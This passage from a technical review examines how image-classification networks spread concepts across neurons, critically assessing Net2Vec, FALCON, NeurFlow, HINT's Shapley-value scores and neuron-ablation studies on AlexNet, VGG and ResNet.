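Net2Vec scored the combinations on pictures it had not used to fit the weights, so memorising the training set with 256 weights would not have raised the scores. For most concepts, the extra weights captured something that also holds in new pictures. A classifier can read out more information about these concepts from several neurons than from one, and in that sense the information is spread over several neurons.

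Like any probe, Net2Vec doesn't show that the network itself combines those neurons. If 256 neurons each correlate weakly with dogs for different reasons, a probe can combine them into a good dog classifier, even when AlexNet's later layers weight them quite differently or ignore some of them.

The classification score with all the neurons gives no information about individual neurons. Rotating the layer, as Bau and colleagues did, would not change the best possible score, because one could rotate the weights to match. Only the results for small $F$ depend on which directions are neurons, so they are the more relevant evidence. They suggest that most concepts are neither confined to one neuron nor spread evenly over all 256.

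One could test whether the network uses a combination by switching off the neurons with the largest weights for dog and checking whether it gets worse at recognising dogs in particular. Among these early studies, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment with groups comes closest to this test. But they chose their neurons by their effect on a class score, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing by a fitted classifier's weights would have given the same neurons.

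### Neurons that several concepts share

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether individual neurons are useful for several concepts by finding the single best neuron for each concept, then counting how many concepts each neuron was best for. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of the neurons were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were best for at least 30 in classification. In most layers, many neurons were not the best for any concept.

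The first layer has only 64 neurons, so the 682 concepts must share them, at an average of 10.7 per neuron. If the concepts were assigned at random, one would expect fewer than one neuron to have 20 or more, so chance does not explain the concentration. Its meaning is less clear, because every concept has a best neuron even if no neuron matches it well. A first-layer neuron that detects a simple edge or patch of colour could be the best match for 20 kinds of object without encoding any of them.

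The individual examples are easier to interpret. Neuron 66 in the last convolutional layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In HINT's terms it is multimodal, but a person could reasonably say it detects one thing, the body of a farm animal. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They suggest it may detect a more general pattern that people don't notice. All three are found where an object meets the ground, which might be part of that pattern.

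The earlier studies reported little sharing between classes. Agrawal and colleagues listed the 50 most heavily weighted neurons for each class and found little overlap, although related classes shared more. They took this as further evidence of a distributed representation. But Hinton and colleagues define a distributed representation as one in which each unit helps to represent many things, so little overlap would be evidence against one. Some sharing is also hard to avoid with lists this long, because 20 lists of 50 put each of the 256 neurons on nearly four lists on average.

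Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' lists are shorter, with about nine neurons for each of 16 classes, and contain 105 different neurons. Choosing nine neurons at random for each class would give about 112 different neurons. The classes therefore shared neurons about as often as expected by chance, though they too describe this as little sharing.

Net2Vec also allows a finer comparison of concepts, because the weights for each concept form a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. Fong and Vedaldi compared these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In segmentation, the nearest concept to dog was cat (0.81), followed by horse and muzzle (both 0.73). A value of 0.81 is possible only if much of the weight for dog and cat is on the same neurons, so it is better evidence that concepts share neurons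 than the count of best neurons.

Even so, the way the weights were fitted probably exaggerates the similarity. The dog weights only had to separate dogs from everything else in pictures with dogs, and few of those pictures would also contain cats. A combination that detected furry animals would have done well for both dogs and cats. Among the classification vectors, the nearest concepts to dog were muzzle (0.73) and paw (0.65), and the nearest to bedroom was headboard (0.90). But pictures of bedrooms tend to include headboards, so the two classifiers were trained on similar pictures and would have learned similar weights whatever the network did.

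Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors, as researchers had done with word vectors. When they subtracted green from grass and added blue, the nearest concept to the result was sky. The cosine similarity was only 0.17, while the nearest of 682 random vectors in 256 dimensions would typically score about 0.2. The result is notable only because sky is a sensible match, and a handful of examples can't show how often that happens.

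### Finding groups without a list of concepts

Net2Vec can only find groups of neurons for concepts that somebody has labelled. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, a method that starts from the neurons instead, and applies it mainly to the final layer of image networks trained without labels. Other programs can use that layer's outputs for tasks such as classification.

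For each picture, FALCON lists the neurons whose activation exceeds a high threshold. Pictures with identical lists form a set, and the neurons on the list are a candidate group. If the set has more than ten pictures and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates them as similar enough, FALCON counts the group as interpretable. It then names the group with words from captions that CLIP matches to the pictures, and discards words that apply equally well to similar pictures in which the neurons are not very active. This step removed "dog" and "white" from one neuron's description, leaving words specific to the Komondor, a breed with a corded coat.

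In a ResNet-50 trained with the DINO method, neuron 763 fires on fly agaric mushrooms and on coral, and neuron 1927 fires on morel mushrooms and on rockets. The pictures that strongly activate both neurons show morels. When neuron 763 fires together with neuron 1007, the pictures show coral reefs. Each pair is much less ambiguous than its neurons are individually, which suggests how a network could get precise information from polysemantic neurons.

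Net2Vec combines neurons with a weighted sum, unlike the earlier studies. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pooled neurons so that any one of them could detect the part, which helps to find more examples. FALCON requires all the neurons in a group to fire, which narrows the examples down. A weighted sum can have some of both effects.

Kalibhat and colleagues report that single neurons can explain less than 20% of the layer, and that groups make much more of it interpretable. The first figure depends heavily on their threshold, which is 16 standard deviations above the average activation. Only 0.68% of neurons exceeded it for more than ten pictures in a ResNet-50 trained with labels, compared with 25.6% in one trained without labels using BYOL. The comparison between single neurons and groups also favours groups, because pictures that strongly activate two neurons will usually be more alike than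 pictures that strongly activate one, and because their method, FALCON, keeps only groups whose pictures are alike. Many of the groups have only one or two neurons, though a few have as many as nine. People recruited online judged 84% of the words that FALCON ranked highest to be relevant, but this tests the descriptions, not whether the network uses the groups.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adds tests of whether the network uses the neurons, and it needs no list of concepts. It describes a neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most, then looks for "core" neurons in the previous layer, whose removal would most change that set of patches. Trying every set of neurons would take too long, so it estimates each neuron's influence from the network's gradients, which measure how much a small change in one activation affects another. It then clusters each core neuron's patches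 by similarity and groups neurons with matching clusters. A neuron with two different kinds of patches can belong to two groups, so the method allows for both collaborative and multimodal neurons.

In tests on 50 ImageNet classes, switching off core neurons reduced the accuracy of ResNet50 and GoogLeNet much more than switching off the same number of random neurons. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while switching off random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. These results show that the core neurons are important, but random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, and the tests don't show that the core neurons are divided into the right groups.

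Cao and colleagues tested the groups more directly in a smaller experiment on ResNet50, which sometimes labels pictures of flowers as "bee". In one of its late layers, they found groups of neurons for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Switching off the petal group or the background group changed the wrong predictions to something other than "bee", while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The pictures whose bee score fell most when a group was switched off also contained the feature assigned to that group. For this class, at least, the network relies on groups of neurons that correspond to something a person can name.

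## Scoring neurons against a hierarchy of concepts: HINT

Net2Vec fits a combination of neurons for each concept on a list, without using the relationships between the concepts. Wang and colleagues asked whether a network trained only on narrow labels, such as husky and Persian cat, also has neurons for broader categories, such as carnivore and animal. Their method, HINT (Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer), scores every neuron in a layer against every concept in a hierarchy. The results are fairly good evidence that many neurons carry information about a broad concept, but weaker evidence for multimodal neurons, because a neuron can score high for a concept it does not respond to.

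### From class labels to concept classifiers

The concepts are ImageNet's categories and the broader WordNet concepts above them. The broadest concept that Wang and colleagues studied is "whole", which covers animals, people and plants. Animals include vertebrates, vertebrates include mammals and birds, and mammals include carnivores, which include canines. A photograph labelled "husky" therefore also counts as a picture of a canine, a carnivore, a mammal and so on, without new labels. Network Dissection would also need someone to outline the husky, but HINT estimates from the network itself which parts of the picture matter.

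To do this, HINT runs the picture through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. For each position $p$ on that layer's grid, it calculates how much the network's score for the picture's own label would change if the activations there changed slightly:

$$s(p) = \frac{\partial f^{C}(x)}{\partial z(p)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $C$ is its label, $f^{C}$ is the network's score for that label, and $z(p)$ is the list of all the neurons' activations at position $p$. Researchers call the result a saliency map. Since $s(p)$ has one number for each neuron, HINT reduces it to a single number, the square root of the sum of the squares, and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. Positions at 0.5 or above become "responsible regions" for the concept, and the rest become background. The version that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail averages the gradients over several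 copies of the picture with random noise added. They report that four other ways to calculate saliency also worked well.

Squaring removes the minus signs, so a position counts as responsible if the label's score is sensitive to it in either direction. If a cat next to the husky lowers the network's score for "husky", the cat's position may end up among the examples of huskies.

HINT then trains a linear classifier for each concept, like the probes described earlier. The positive examples are the positions responsible for the concept, and the negative examples are the positions responsible for other concepts, plus the background. (This can't be quite literal for nested concepts, because a position responsible for "husky" would then be both a positive and a negative example of "mammal".) The classifier can mark where the concept is in a new picture. Classifiers for broad concepts tend to mark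 whole objects, and those for narrow concepts distinctive details such as eyes and heads.

### Dividing the credit between neurons

The simplest way to score neurons is by their weights in the classifier, as Fong and Vedaldi did when they ranked neurons for Net2Vec. Wang and colleagues object that this treats neurons as independent, when a neuron may be of little use alone but valuable alongside others. They instead use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players.

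The idea is to assemble the team one player at a time, record how much each player adds on joining, and average the results over every possible order. For $n$ neurons, the Shapley value of neuron $d$ is

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_\pi(d)\cup\{d\}\big) - v\big(P_\pi(d)\big)\Big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the classifier's score when it can use only the neurons in the set $S$, $\pi$ runs over all the orders, and $P_\pi(d)$ is the set of neurons that come before $d$ in that order.

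Suppose a classifier scores 0.5 with no neurons, 0.6 with neuron A, 0.5 with neuron B and 0.9 with both. There are only two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.15, which add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. B gets credit even though it is useless alone, because A is much more useful with B. B might, for example, help distinguish between the different things that make A fire.

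No computer could work through every order for a real layer. For each neuron in a layer of 512, there are $2^{511}$ possible sets of other neurons, a number with 154 digits. HINT therefore draws $M$ sets at random, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling. Its score for neuron $d$ and concept $e$ is

$$\phi_{d,e} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{r}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L_e^{\langle S_i\cup d\rangle}(r) - L_e^{\langle S_i\rangle}(r)\Big)\right|$$

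where $r$ runs over $N$ positions, taken from the responsible regions of all the concepts and from the background, and $S_i$ is a random set of neurons that doesn't include $d$. $L_e^{\langle S\rangle}$ is the concept's classifier after HINT has replaced the values of every neuron outside $S$ with random ones and retrained the classifier.

The scores fill a neuron-by-concept table like the made-up one earlier. Sorting a column gives the concept's collaborative neurons, and sorting a row shows whether a neuron is multimodal.

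### Whether the score captures collaboration

The retraining matters more than it may seem. If the classifier kept its original weights, replacing neuron $d$'s value with a random one would change the weighted sum by the same amount whichever other neurons were present. Before the final squeeze into a confidence, the neuron's Shapley value would be

$$\alpha_d\,(r_d - \bar r_d)$$

where $\alpha_d$ is its weight, $r_d$ is its activation at that position and $\bar r_d$ is its average activation. No other neuron appears in this expression, so it can't reflect collaboration. The squeeze would bring in a little, since a given change in the sum makes less difference when the confidence is already close to 0 or 1.

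*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies neurons in models for tabular data, used a similar score for comparison. It trained one linear classifier per concept and picked the neuron with the largest average absolute Shapley value. It notes that in this setting, when the activations are centred on their averages, the method is equivalent to common gradient-based explanations, such as multiplying each input by its gradient.

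HINT probably did not retrain its classifiers in full. Wang and colleagues report that training a classifier takes one to three minutes and that calculating the Shapley values takes about five minutes. Even a single random set for each of 512 neurons would require retraining 1,024 classifiers, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. The retraining may have been very brief, or the scores may come from classifiers with fixed weights. If the weights were fixed, HINT's score would mostly combine the size of a neuron's weight with how much its activation varies.

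This affects how to interpret a test in which Wang and colleagues chose 20 neurons from a late layer of VGG19 by Shapley value, by the size of the classifier's weights, or at random. They trained new classifiers on each set of 20 and used them to locate objects in PASCAL pictures. The neurons with the highest Shapley values did best, which they attribute to the Shapley value accounting for collaboration. But ranking by weight alone favours neurons with low activations, as it did in Net2Vec's classification task. The Shapley value could have done better by correcting for this, even if the neurons didn't collaborate.

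The test also measured the share of the object that the classifier's mask covers. This measure is generous, because a mask of the entire picture would score 100%. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment on chest X-rays, the network DenseNet161 scored 94.1% on it for locating signs of COVID-19 because it highlighted nearly everything, but its IoU was 18.2%. In the test with 20 neurons, the IoU was no higher than about 12% for any of the three selections, although the neurons with high Shapley values still scored highest.

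### What HINT found in VGG19 and Inception v3

Wang and colleagues looked most closely at the VGG19 layer named features.30, where they listed the ten highest-scoring neurons for each concept. Neuron 445 ranked first for animal, vertebrate, mammal and carnivore. Neurons 199 and 445 contributed to both mammal and bird, and neuron 199 also contributed to car. Neurons 322 and 347 contributed to both reptile and bird. They conclude from such results that networks embed broad concepts in their neurons without being trained on those concepts.

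They also followed one concept, mammal, through five layers of VGG19, and the table gives the mammal classifier's F1 score at each layer. F1 combines the share of mammal positions that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Layer | F1 for mammal |
|---|---|
| features.10 | 0.04 |
| features.14 | 0.11 |
| features.20 | 0.46 |
| features.25 | 0.66 |
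| features.30 | about 0.8 |

The rise fits the common finding that later layers represent more abstract concepts. But some of the rise is inevitable, because each position in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image. A patch of fur or a short edge is rarely enough to identify a mammal, even if the layer as a whole contains all the information needed. Even at features.10, where the classifier barely works, HINT lists ten "responsible" neurons for mammal, so being on a list means little unless the classifier is good.

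The classifier at features.30 was fairly specific. By the same coverage measure, it scored 76.4% on pictures of mammals but only 8.8% on pictures of people and 3.6% on pictures of plants. Most of the ImageNet pictures have no object outlines, so Wang and colleagues used saliency maps to define where the object was. This check is partly circular because the classifier had also learned from saliency maps.

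In a layer of Inception v3 with 768 neurons, 711 scored above zero for animal, 615 for person and 387 for plant. Wang and colleagues suggest that fewer neurons are responsible for plants because ImageNet has few categories of plants. But a score above zero is weak evidence that a neuron is responsible for a concept, because the formula takes absolute values and so can't produce a negative score. A neuron that barely changes the classifier's confidence counts the same as one that largely determines it.

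The count for plant is also hard to reconcile with the formula. If scores can't fall below zero, the other 381 neurons must have scored exactly zero, which means the plant classifier gave them zero weight. Linear classifiers rarely do that unless the training method pushes small weights to zero. Either Wang and colleagues used such a method or the published scores don't quite follow the formula.

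### Locating birds with a tenth of the neurons

The best evidence that the scores mean something comes from a test on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Wang and colleagues trained animal classifiers on only the highest-scoring 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of a layer's neurons, and used each classifier to draw a box around the bird. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 50%. For comparison, they repeated the test with the same number of neurons chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes:

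| Neurons used | VGG16, top | VGG16, random | ResNet50, top | ResNet50, random | Inception v3, top | Inception v3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 4.7 | 49.0 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 65.2 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 55.8 | 34.2 |
| 40% | 61.3 | 60.5 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| 80% | 64.8 | 61.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 53.0 |

As expected, the top neurons' advantage over random ones is largest when few neurons are used. With 10% of ResNet50's neurons (about 102 of 1,024), the top neurons got 60.2% of the boxes right and random ones 4.7%. With 80%, the figures were 80.2% and 76.5%, but a random 80% would on average include four-fifths of the top 80%, so the two sets could not have performed very differently. HINT's scores identify neurons that are useful for finding animals, even in pictures from a collection that HINT had not used to choose those neurons.

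These results support the idea of collaborative neurons in a loose sense, since a group of high-scoring neurons contains enough information to locate an animal. They don't establish how large the group is. ResNet50's accuracy was still rising between 40% and 80%, so by this measure the group for animal includes hundreds of neurons, and the lists of ten cover only a small part of it.

Wang and colleagues infer that ResNet50 and Inception v3 rely more on collaboration between neurons than VGG16, whose neurons work more independently. Accuracy in ResNet50 rises steadily as the classifier uses more neurons, while in VGG16 it barely changes. They also cite the neurons' scores for the concept "animal", which fall off more gradually from highest to lowest in ResNet50. But Inception v3 resembles VGG16 in this respect, which conflicts with the evidence from accuracy.

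In VGG16, a random tenth of the layer's neurons got 56.2% of the boxes right. This suggests that many neurons carry overlapping information about animals, so that almost any 51 of them are enough to locate one. Wang and colleagues write instead that few VGG16 neurons are responsible for animal. That seems less likely, because if there were only ten such neurons, a random tenth of the layer would contain just one of them on average. In ResNet50, by contrast, it matters a lot which tenth one chooses.

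Boxes are also a crude measure. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the picture, so for VGG16, marking a rough area in the middle may often be enough to match the box. The 4.7% for random ResNet50 neurons may be low partly because those classifiers seldom scored any region high enough to mark it.

HINT also did better than several methods designed to locate objects. On the bird photographs, its best result with ResNet50 was 80.2%, against 73.7% for the best of the others. This is little evidence about individual neurons, because that result used 80% of the layer. HINT also only had to find an animal, whereas the other methods, according to Wang and colleagues, were tied to a classifier that had to be retrained on the bird photographs.

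### What the absolute values hide

The supplement to HINT lists four properties of Shapley values and claims that HINT's scores have them all. At least two of these claims are wrong, including the one about "efficiency", which means that the neurons' contributions add up to the total change, as 0.25 and 0.15 did in the example. If neuron A raises the dog classifier's confidence by 0.3 at some position and neuron B lowers it by 0.2, their true contributions add up to 0.1, but the absolute values add up to 0.5. The supplement's equation sets the sum of the scores equal to the average difference between the classifier's confidence and its expected confidence. Over all positions that average should be about zero, so the equation could hold only if every neuron scored about zero.

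Another property is additivity, which means that if a classifier is the sum of two smaller ones, a neuron's score for the whole should be the sum of its scores for the parts. Taking absolute values can violate this. A neuron that raises one part's output by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2 scores 0.2 on each part, but zero on the whole instead of 0.4.

Despite these failures, a neuron with no influence on the classifier should still score zero, and it is reasonable to rank neurons by average influence. But the scores aren't shares of a total, so one can't conclude from them that ten neurons account for half of the classifier's ability to recognize mammals.

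A larger problem is that a neuron can score as contributing to a concept without ever responding to it. For example, when a neuron that fires only on birds is active, that is evidence against a car, and it might lower a car classifier's confidence from 0.3 to 0.1. If birds take up a tenth of the positions, these alone give the neuron a score of 0.02 for car. The score rises a little more at positions with a car, because the neuron not firing there makes a bird less likely.

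Removing the absolute values would not solve this problem. The silent neuron raises the classifier's confidence at the positions with cars, so its contribution there is positive even without absolute values. Testing whether a neuron responds to cars requires looking at its activations on cars.

The same applies to collaborative neurons. HINT's ten neurons for "animal" could include some that fire on animals and some that fire on grass or buildings. All of them would help a classifier find animals, but most people would not say that a neuron that fires on buildings encodes the concept of an animal.

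### Neuron 199 and the wheels of cars

Neuron 199 of VGG19 is HINT's main example of a neuron used for concepts that people consider unrelated. In the published paper, Wang and colleagues explain that the bird classifier marks the wheels of cars because bird and car share multimodal neurons. That would fit with neuron 199 detecting a rounded shape common to birds and cars.

The neuron's own activation maps, shown in the supplement, suggest otherwise. Wang and colleagues write that neuron 199 activates on the heads of birds "while deactivating the wheels of car", and conclude that it can detect both birds and cars. But if its activation is high on birds and low on wheels, it detects birds, and its low activation merely helps a classifier to recognise cars. If high values of the neuron count as evidence for birds, low values on wheels would also make the bird classifier less likely to mark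 them, so other neurons must be responsible for the wheels it does mark.

Neuron 199 may still be connected with cars. A neuron can have a low value because nothing it responds to is present, or because something in the picture suppresses it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer et al., 2026) calls the second case an "encoded absence". It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when the neuron has a negative weight on an earlier neuron that detects the concept, along with some other input that makes it fire when the concept is missing.

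Hesse and colleagues found that this kind of suppression is common. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each one. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the neuron least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches made little difference, so pasting something into the picture does not by itself explain the large drops.

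Hesse and colleagues also found several individual ResNet-50 neurons that fire for one kind of animal and are suppressed by a similar one. One example involves two dog breeds, the Border Collie and the Leonberger. Such a neuron would help to recognise both breeds, so HINT could classify it as multimodal, although it tells them apart. They point out that many methods for explaining networks record the size of an effect but not its sign, which hides this kind of suppression.

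Activation maps alone can't show whether neuron 199 carries specific information about wheels or is an ordinary bird detector that happens to be useful to a car classifier. The obvious test would be to paste wheels into pictures of birds and see whether the neuron's activation falls further than it does with random patches. If it did, calling the neuron multimodal would be defensible.

The "bird" column is also uncertain, because much of what HINT measures as bird may be something simpler, such as a pointed outline like a beak. Wang and colleagues altered 300 pictures of other things just enough to make VGG19 label them as birds, then used the bird classifier to find which parts it now classified as bird. They inspected these parts and judged that most contained pointed shapes, such as the only pointed part of a coffee mug. A new classifier trained on just these parts located real birds with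 64.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary bird classifier. Neuron 199's response to birds' heads would fit this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested the neuron on pointed objects that aren't birds.

### Nested concepts and lists of ten

HINT calculates saliency from the picture's own label, so a husky picture has the same responsible region whether the concept is canine, carnivore, mammal, vertebrate or animal. A neuron that simply fired on carnivores would therefore have a good chance of ranking highly for the three broader concepts too, and neuron 445 may be such a neuron. To check, one could train the mammal classifier without carnivores and see whether neuron 445 still came first for other mammals, such as monkeys and whales.

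For concepts that aren't nested, the overlap between lists should be compared with what chance would produce. Two lists of ten neurons drawn at random from 512 share at least one neuron about 18% of the time, and at least two only 1% or 2% of the time. Mammal and bird share at least two neurons, and so do reptile and bird, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either pair. For bird and car, Wang and colleagues name only neuron 199. If the two lists share no others, that overlap could easily be due to chance, especially since they could choose the example from many pairs of concepts.

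Overlap beyond chance still doesn't prove that a neuron has any special connection with the concepts. Some neurons may vary more than others, or carry information about many things, and HINT would tend to rank these highly for almost any concept. A useful control would be to run HINT on invented concepts, such as random sets of 50 ImageNet categories. If neurons 199 and 445 often reached the top ten for these too, their high scores for mammal and bird would be much weaker evidence of a special connection. The control would also help test whether the network has learned WordNet's hierarchy, because a classifier with 512 weights may be able to separate some arbitrary groups of categories from the rest.

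Wang and colleagues chose to list ten neurons for every concept, so the lists themselves are no evidence that concepts have groups of neurons. The tests that used 10% to 80% of the neurons to locate birds are much more useful for judging this.

### Stated limits and later work

Wang and colleagues note that HINT can't handle concepts outside its hierarchy and works poorly for concepts more specific than the categories the network learned to label. When ImageNet's categories are the lowest level of the hierarchy, HINT doesn't score neurons for beak, pointed shape, fur or "rounded thing near the ground". Concepts like these might explain why a neuron scores for both bird and another category. HINT can therefore show that a neuron serves two concepts, but it can't find a simpler concept that accounts for both.

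Other researchers have used much larger vocabularies. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) draws its labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes based on Wikipedia. Its technique, Concept Induction, applies logical reasoning to find a description that fits a neuron. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applied the same technique to 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier and confirmed labels for 32 of them. A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of new pictures matching it activated the neuron. One of the 32, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of the matching pictures but also to about 53% of the others, so a larger vocabulary doesn't prevent a neuron from responding to far more than its label describes. Both studies label neurons one at a time, so they don't test HINT's claims about groups.

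No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat HINT's results, although Wang and colleagues have released their code. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes the method, including how to read the table by column and by row, but reports no new test of it. Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, also use Shapley values, but combine them with activation maps to show which concepts matter in a particular picture, and where. They don't check HINT's lists of neurons.

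The most direct criticism comes from Cao and colleagues, who developed NeurFlow. They credit HINT with finding groups of neurons that encode the same concept, but object that it does not explore how these groups influence the network's output. HINT does use the output to choose responsible regions, since saliency measures how sensitive the network's score is to each position. Every later step depends on classifiers that Wang and colleagues added. Testing whether VGG19 itself needs neuron 445 to recognise animals would require switching the neuron off or applying Shapley values to the network's own performance, as Neuron Shapley does.

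## Removing neurons to see what the network needs

Network Dissection, Net2Vec and HINT's probes all use the activations of an intact network, so they can't show whether later layers depend on a neuron. Ablation can, because switching off a neuron that later layers don't use has no effect. But switching off a neuron they do use may also have no effect if another neuron can do the same job.

### How redundancy misleads

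Switching a neuron off, or ablating it, means fixing its output to the same value for every picture, so that it no longer carries information. The value is usually zero or the neuron's average activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing neurons at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero, so the amount of damage is not directly comparable between studies that made different choices. In most of the studies described here, the researchers did not retrain the network after ablation. Retraining can let the remaining neurons take over.

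Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for everything else. The network labels a picture "dog" if their sum is above some threshold. The table gives the share of dogs it recognises:

| Switched off | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

With the lower threshold, a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Each neuron seems responsible for all of the network's ability to recognise dogs when the threshold is higher. At both thresholds, the researcher has to remove both neurons together to get the right answer for the pair. But a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and vastly more groups of three or more, so researchers have to decide which groups to test.

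Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same objection to removing single neurons in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Real networks seem to have some redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different neurons redundantly represented some features, which made the network more robust to damage. Retraining restored performance to within four percentage points, even after about 80% of the neurons in the most important layers were removed.

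Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so a network does better if it keeps copies of important signals. Morcos and colleagues used dropout to train small networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they then removed neurons, accuracy held up until the share removed was about the share that dropout had switched off in training, and then fell quickly. One would expect this if the networks had made only as many copies as they needed.

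### Neurons that favour one class

Morcos and colleagues' main question about individual neurons was whether those that favour one class matter more than others. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

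Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from three networks and measured how much the error on new pictures rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons may be a misleading way to understand a network.

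They also removed neurons cumulatively, in random order, to measure how much a network relies on "single directions", meaning single neurons or particular combinations of them. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Of 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any one neuron. This is compatible with collaborative neurons but not specific evidence for them. A network could withstand random removals because several neurons encode each concept, or because it recognises each class from many different concepts.

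Class selectivity is also a poor guide to how many things a neuron responds to. If a neuron fired equally strongly for 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and never for the others, its selectivity would still be about 0.91. Morcos and colleagues also note that they didn't test selectivity for features. A wheel detector may be highly specific to wheels even though many classes contain them.

### Large losses in a few classes

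Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one neuron hardly affects overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

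Both results follow from the same data, because overall accuracy is the average over the classes. A fall of 0.2 points in the average of 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points summed across them, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points. Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

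A few of the 365 classes will do badly by chance, so some loss in the worst-affected class is inevitable. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as in Network Dissection, the worst losses were smaller. The class-specific damage is therefore partly a property of individual neurons. Removing a more selective neuron also tended to cause a larger loss in its worst-affected class, even though it did less damage overall.

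These results suggest that the network had no complete backup for its bed neuron. But the neuron did not work alone, because the network must still have recognised most of the same youth hostels without it. To study groups of neurons, Zhou and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference. A class therefore depends on a small group of neurons within the layer, which need not all detect the same thing.

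The experiment also shows how a neuron can help the network recognize several classes by detecting one pattern. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a neuron that responds to signs on a white background hurt accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The neuron would look multimodal in a neuron-by-concept table with only those three columns, but it might have only one high entry in a table with a column for signs.

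Training partly determines how much a concept depends on one neuron. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, removing any one neuron from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. Fewer neurons matched labelled concepts under Network Dissection, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. The number of collaborative neurons in one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to the number in another with the same architecture.

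### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation can only show what a finished network needs, and the network learned its other weights with the missing neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos asked instead whether a network has to learn selective neurons at all. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

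so that a negative $\alpha$ makes training reduce selectivity and a positive one makes training increase it.

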